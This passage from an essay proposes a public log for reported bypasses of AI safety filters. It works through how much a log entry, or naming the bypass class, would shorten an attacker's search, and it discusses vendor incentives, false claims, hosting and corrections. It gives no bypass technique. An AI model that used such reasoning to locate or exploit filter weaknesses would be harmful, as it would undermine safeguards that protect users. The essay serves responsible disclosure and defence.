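Suppose half of all filters are soft, meaning that an attacker needs 10 hours on average to find a bypass, and the other half are hard and take 100 hours. An attacker who knows nothing about Porchlight, the invented filter from earlier examples, should expect to spend 55 hours. In the selective log, finders have reported a bypass for 80% of soft filters and 20% of hard ones. In the broad log, they have reported one for 90% of soft filters and 80% of hard ones. The table shows how an entry in each log changes the 55-hour estimate.

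| What the attacker knows about Porchlight | Chance that it is soft | Expected search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55 hours |
| It has an entry in the broad log | 53% | 52 hours |
| It has an entry in the selective log | 80% | 28 hours |
| The same, plus which of eight equally likely classes the bypass belongs to | 80% | 3.5 hours |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for other numbers. An entry tells an attacker least when nearly every product has one, so a log becomes safer as it covers more products. Naming the class of bypass saves an attacker far more work than naming the product, so a log should leave out the class.

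The finder's name can also reveal the class if that person is known for a single technique. Finders should be able to stay anonymous until the embargo ends, as many do on the Zero Day Initiative's list.

The status field could also help attackers, because "No reply after 90 days" suggests that the bypass still works and that nobody is repairing it. In Google Project Zero's experience, a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, but a filter vendor that doesn't read reports may never produce one. The entry still helps deployers more than attackers, because deployers can add a second filter or change supplier, while attackers have to find the bypass first.

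### How a log changes incentives

The clearest benefit of a public log is that it would show when vendors have not responded to a report. If Barton-Cooper had immediately logged his October 2025 report to xAI, companies using xAI's models could have learned of it about ten months earlier. Vendors do respond to this sort of pressure. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some have prioritised its reports over those from finders who set no deadline. A shared log could give independent finders similar leverage, but it might also lead vendors to handle a logged report before a more serious unlogged one.

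A public log would give finders credit without requiring them to publish their methods. Zhu and colleagues write that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead of reaching the developer. A dated log entry would let a finder show an employer or a conference that the work exists, though it won't appeal to everyone because it is less exciting than a screenshot of a successful jailbreak.

A public log could let buyers compare how vendors treat reports, as long as they don't just count entries. For example, one vendor might welcome reports and answer 38 of its 40 entries, while another has no reporting channel and leaves all four of its entries unanswered. The second would look ten times safer by count, but it is clearly the worse supplier. If buyers relied on the count, every vendor would have a reason to close its reporting channel. The log should therefore lead with the share of reports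 that received a reply from a person and show the total less prominently.

Vendors could game that measure too by sending a quick reply and closing the report without examining it. The log can make this harder by recording automated messages, personal replies and decisions with reasons separately.

The greatest danger of a public log is probably false and trivial claims. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through one bounty platform because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded" (*huntr.com discontinued*). Most reports the foundation now receives involve a language model in some way. A log that published every claim would reward people for submitting poor reports by giving them a permanent public record.

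A competitor could deliberately misuse the log, for example by filing 20 variants of one method as 20 entries. Counting a product's failure against all variants of a method as a single entry would remove most of the benefit of doing so. The log should also name the finder's employer or, if the finder is anonymous, at least state whether they work for a competitor.

A log also puts pressure on finders. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has twice audited Anthropic's ledger. In June 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) identified ten findings that had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline without being revealed. His later audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5%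 of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Outsiders could not have made either comparison if Anthropic had kept its records private.

### An example entry

Suppose a finder reports a bypass of Porchlight 3 on 1 March. A week later, the following entry appears in an invented log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 0417 |
| Reported | 1 March |
| Product and version | Porchlight 3, downloadable, default threshold |
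| Finder | Anonymous; not employed by a competitor |
| Contacts tried | Vendor's security address, 1 March |
| Reply | None yet |
| Status | Open |
| Severity | High (finder's rating) |
| Commitment | Fingerprint of the withheld report |
| Vendor's response | None yet |

Deployers can use the version and threshold to check whether the entry concerns them. The severity field has only three levels and addresses Schneier's objection about panic, but Garrity's comparison is a good reason to show who chose the rating. The vendor can fill in the last field in its own words at any time.

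The next table shows how the same entry might look on 30 May, after 90 days, with three different outcomes.

| Field | Unanswered | Rejected | Partial fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts tried | Security address, 1 March; support form, 16 March; log's host, 1 April | Security address, 1 March | Security address, 1 March |
| Reply | Automated message only | From a person, 4 March | From a person, 3 March |
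| Status | No personal reply received | Declined as out of scope, 30 March | Partly fixed in version 3.1, 20 April |
| Severity | Finder: high | Finder: high; vendor: not a vulnerability | Finder: high; vendor: medium |
| Vendor's response | None; host invited one on 1 April | "Our policy excludes missed detections" | "Version 3.1 blocks the reported method in 92% of our tests" |

An entry marked **unanswered** should record that no personal reply arrived, without concluding that the vendor ignored the report. A contributor to the oss-security list, archived by Openwall (2026), warned that many projects now discard AI-generated reports, especially invalid ones, without telling the sender. The email may also have gone to the wrong place. Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no reporting channel, so finders have to guess where to write. This is why the finder in the example tries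 a second address and the host then writes to the vendor too. HiddenLayer gives vendors 15 days to acknowledge its reports, which seems a fair time to wait before trying again.

When a vendor rejects a report, the reason matters more than the rejection itself. "Out of scope" describes the vendor's policy and may lead a customer to buy a different filter. A vendor that answers "could not reproduce" is disputing the finding, while one that answers "duplicate" is confirming it. Readers couldn't tell from Meta's label for Trendyol's report, "informative", why it was rejected, so the log's host should ask vendors to choose from a short list of reasons. When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Google Project Zero publishes its own assessment of the refusal, and it says that vendors have since examined its reports more carefully. To encourage the same care, a log could publish a short reply from the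 finder, provided that the reply didn't describe the method.

Google's tables would have to list this partly fixed bypass as either fixed or overdue, and both would mislead a deployer. The example entry gives the new version, the share of attempts it blocks and who measured that share. The entry stays open while variants of the method still work, but it should not describe those variants, since that could help attackers find them.

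### Who should host it, and how to correct mistakes

Large finders can host their own logs, as Google and Anthropic do. A researcher who reports only one bypass needs a shared log, because no deployer would think to watch that person's website. Possible hosts include CERT/CC, FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The host would need only fingerprints, not methods, so a leak would do little harm. The host should not sell access to withheld reports or make a competing filter.

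Even careful hosts make clerical errors. Google Project Zero's 2025 log lists one Microsoft flaw twice. It also gives a fix time of 98 days for a Pixel flaw whose two dates are 90 days apart, which makes a fix on the last day of the deadline look late. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings when its ledger showed 202, and that bulk updates had given some entries a public reveal date earlier than the day they appeared. Software could prevent most of these errors by calculating totals and durations from the entries and stamping every change with the current date.

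Anthropic's *About this dashboard* has sensible rules for corrections. The company keeps withdrawn entries in the ledger and leaves mistaken advisory numbers visible but struck through. In November 2026 it lowered three published totals, mainly because many of its reports duplicated one another, and it explained the change.

A shared log needs a further step, because the person who made the false claim may not want to withdraw it. Suppose Porchlight's vendor discovers that the finder had tested an application with the filter switched off. The correction could work as follows:

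1. The vendor objects, and the host marks the entry "disputed" the same day.
2. The finder gives the withheld report to an independent reviewer, who checks it against the fingerprint and repeats the test. If the finder refuses, the host withdraws the entry.
3. If the reviewer agrees with the vendor, the host strikes the entry through, adds the reason and takes it out of the vendor's totals.
4. The host sends the correction to everyone who received the original notice.

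If the filter is hosted and the vendor has already changed it, repeating the test may not show whether the original report was correct. The log's host should then label the entry "unconfirmed" and leave it out of the totals, unless the vendor can give the reviewer access to the old version.
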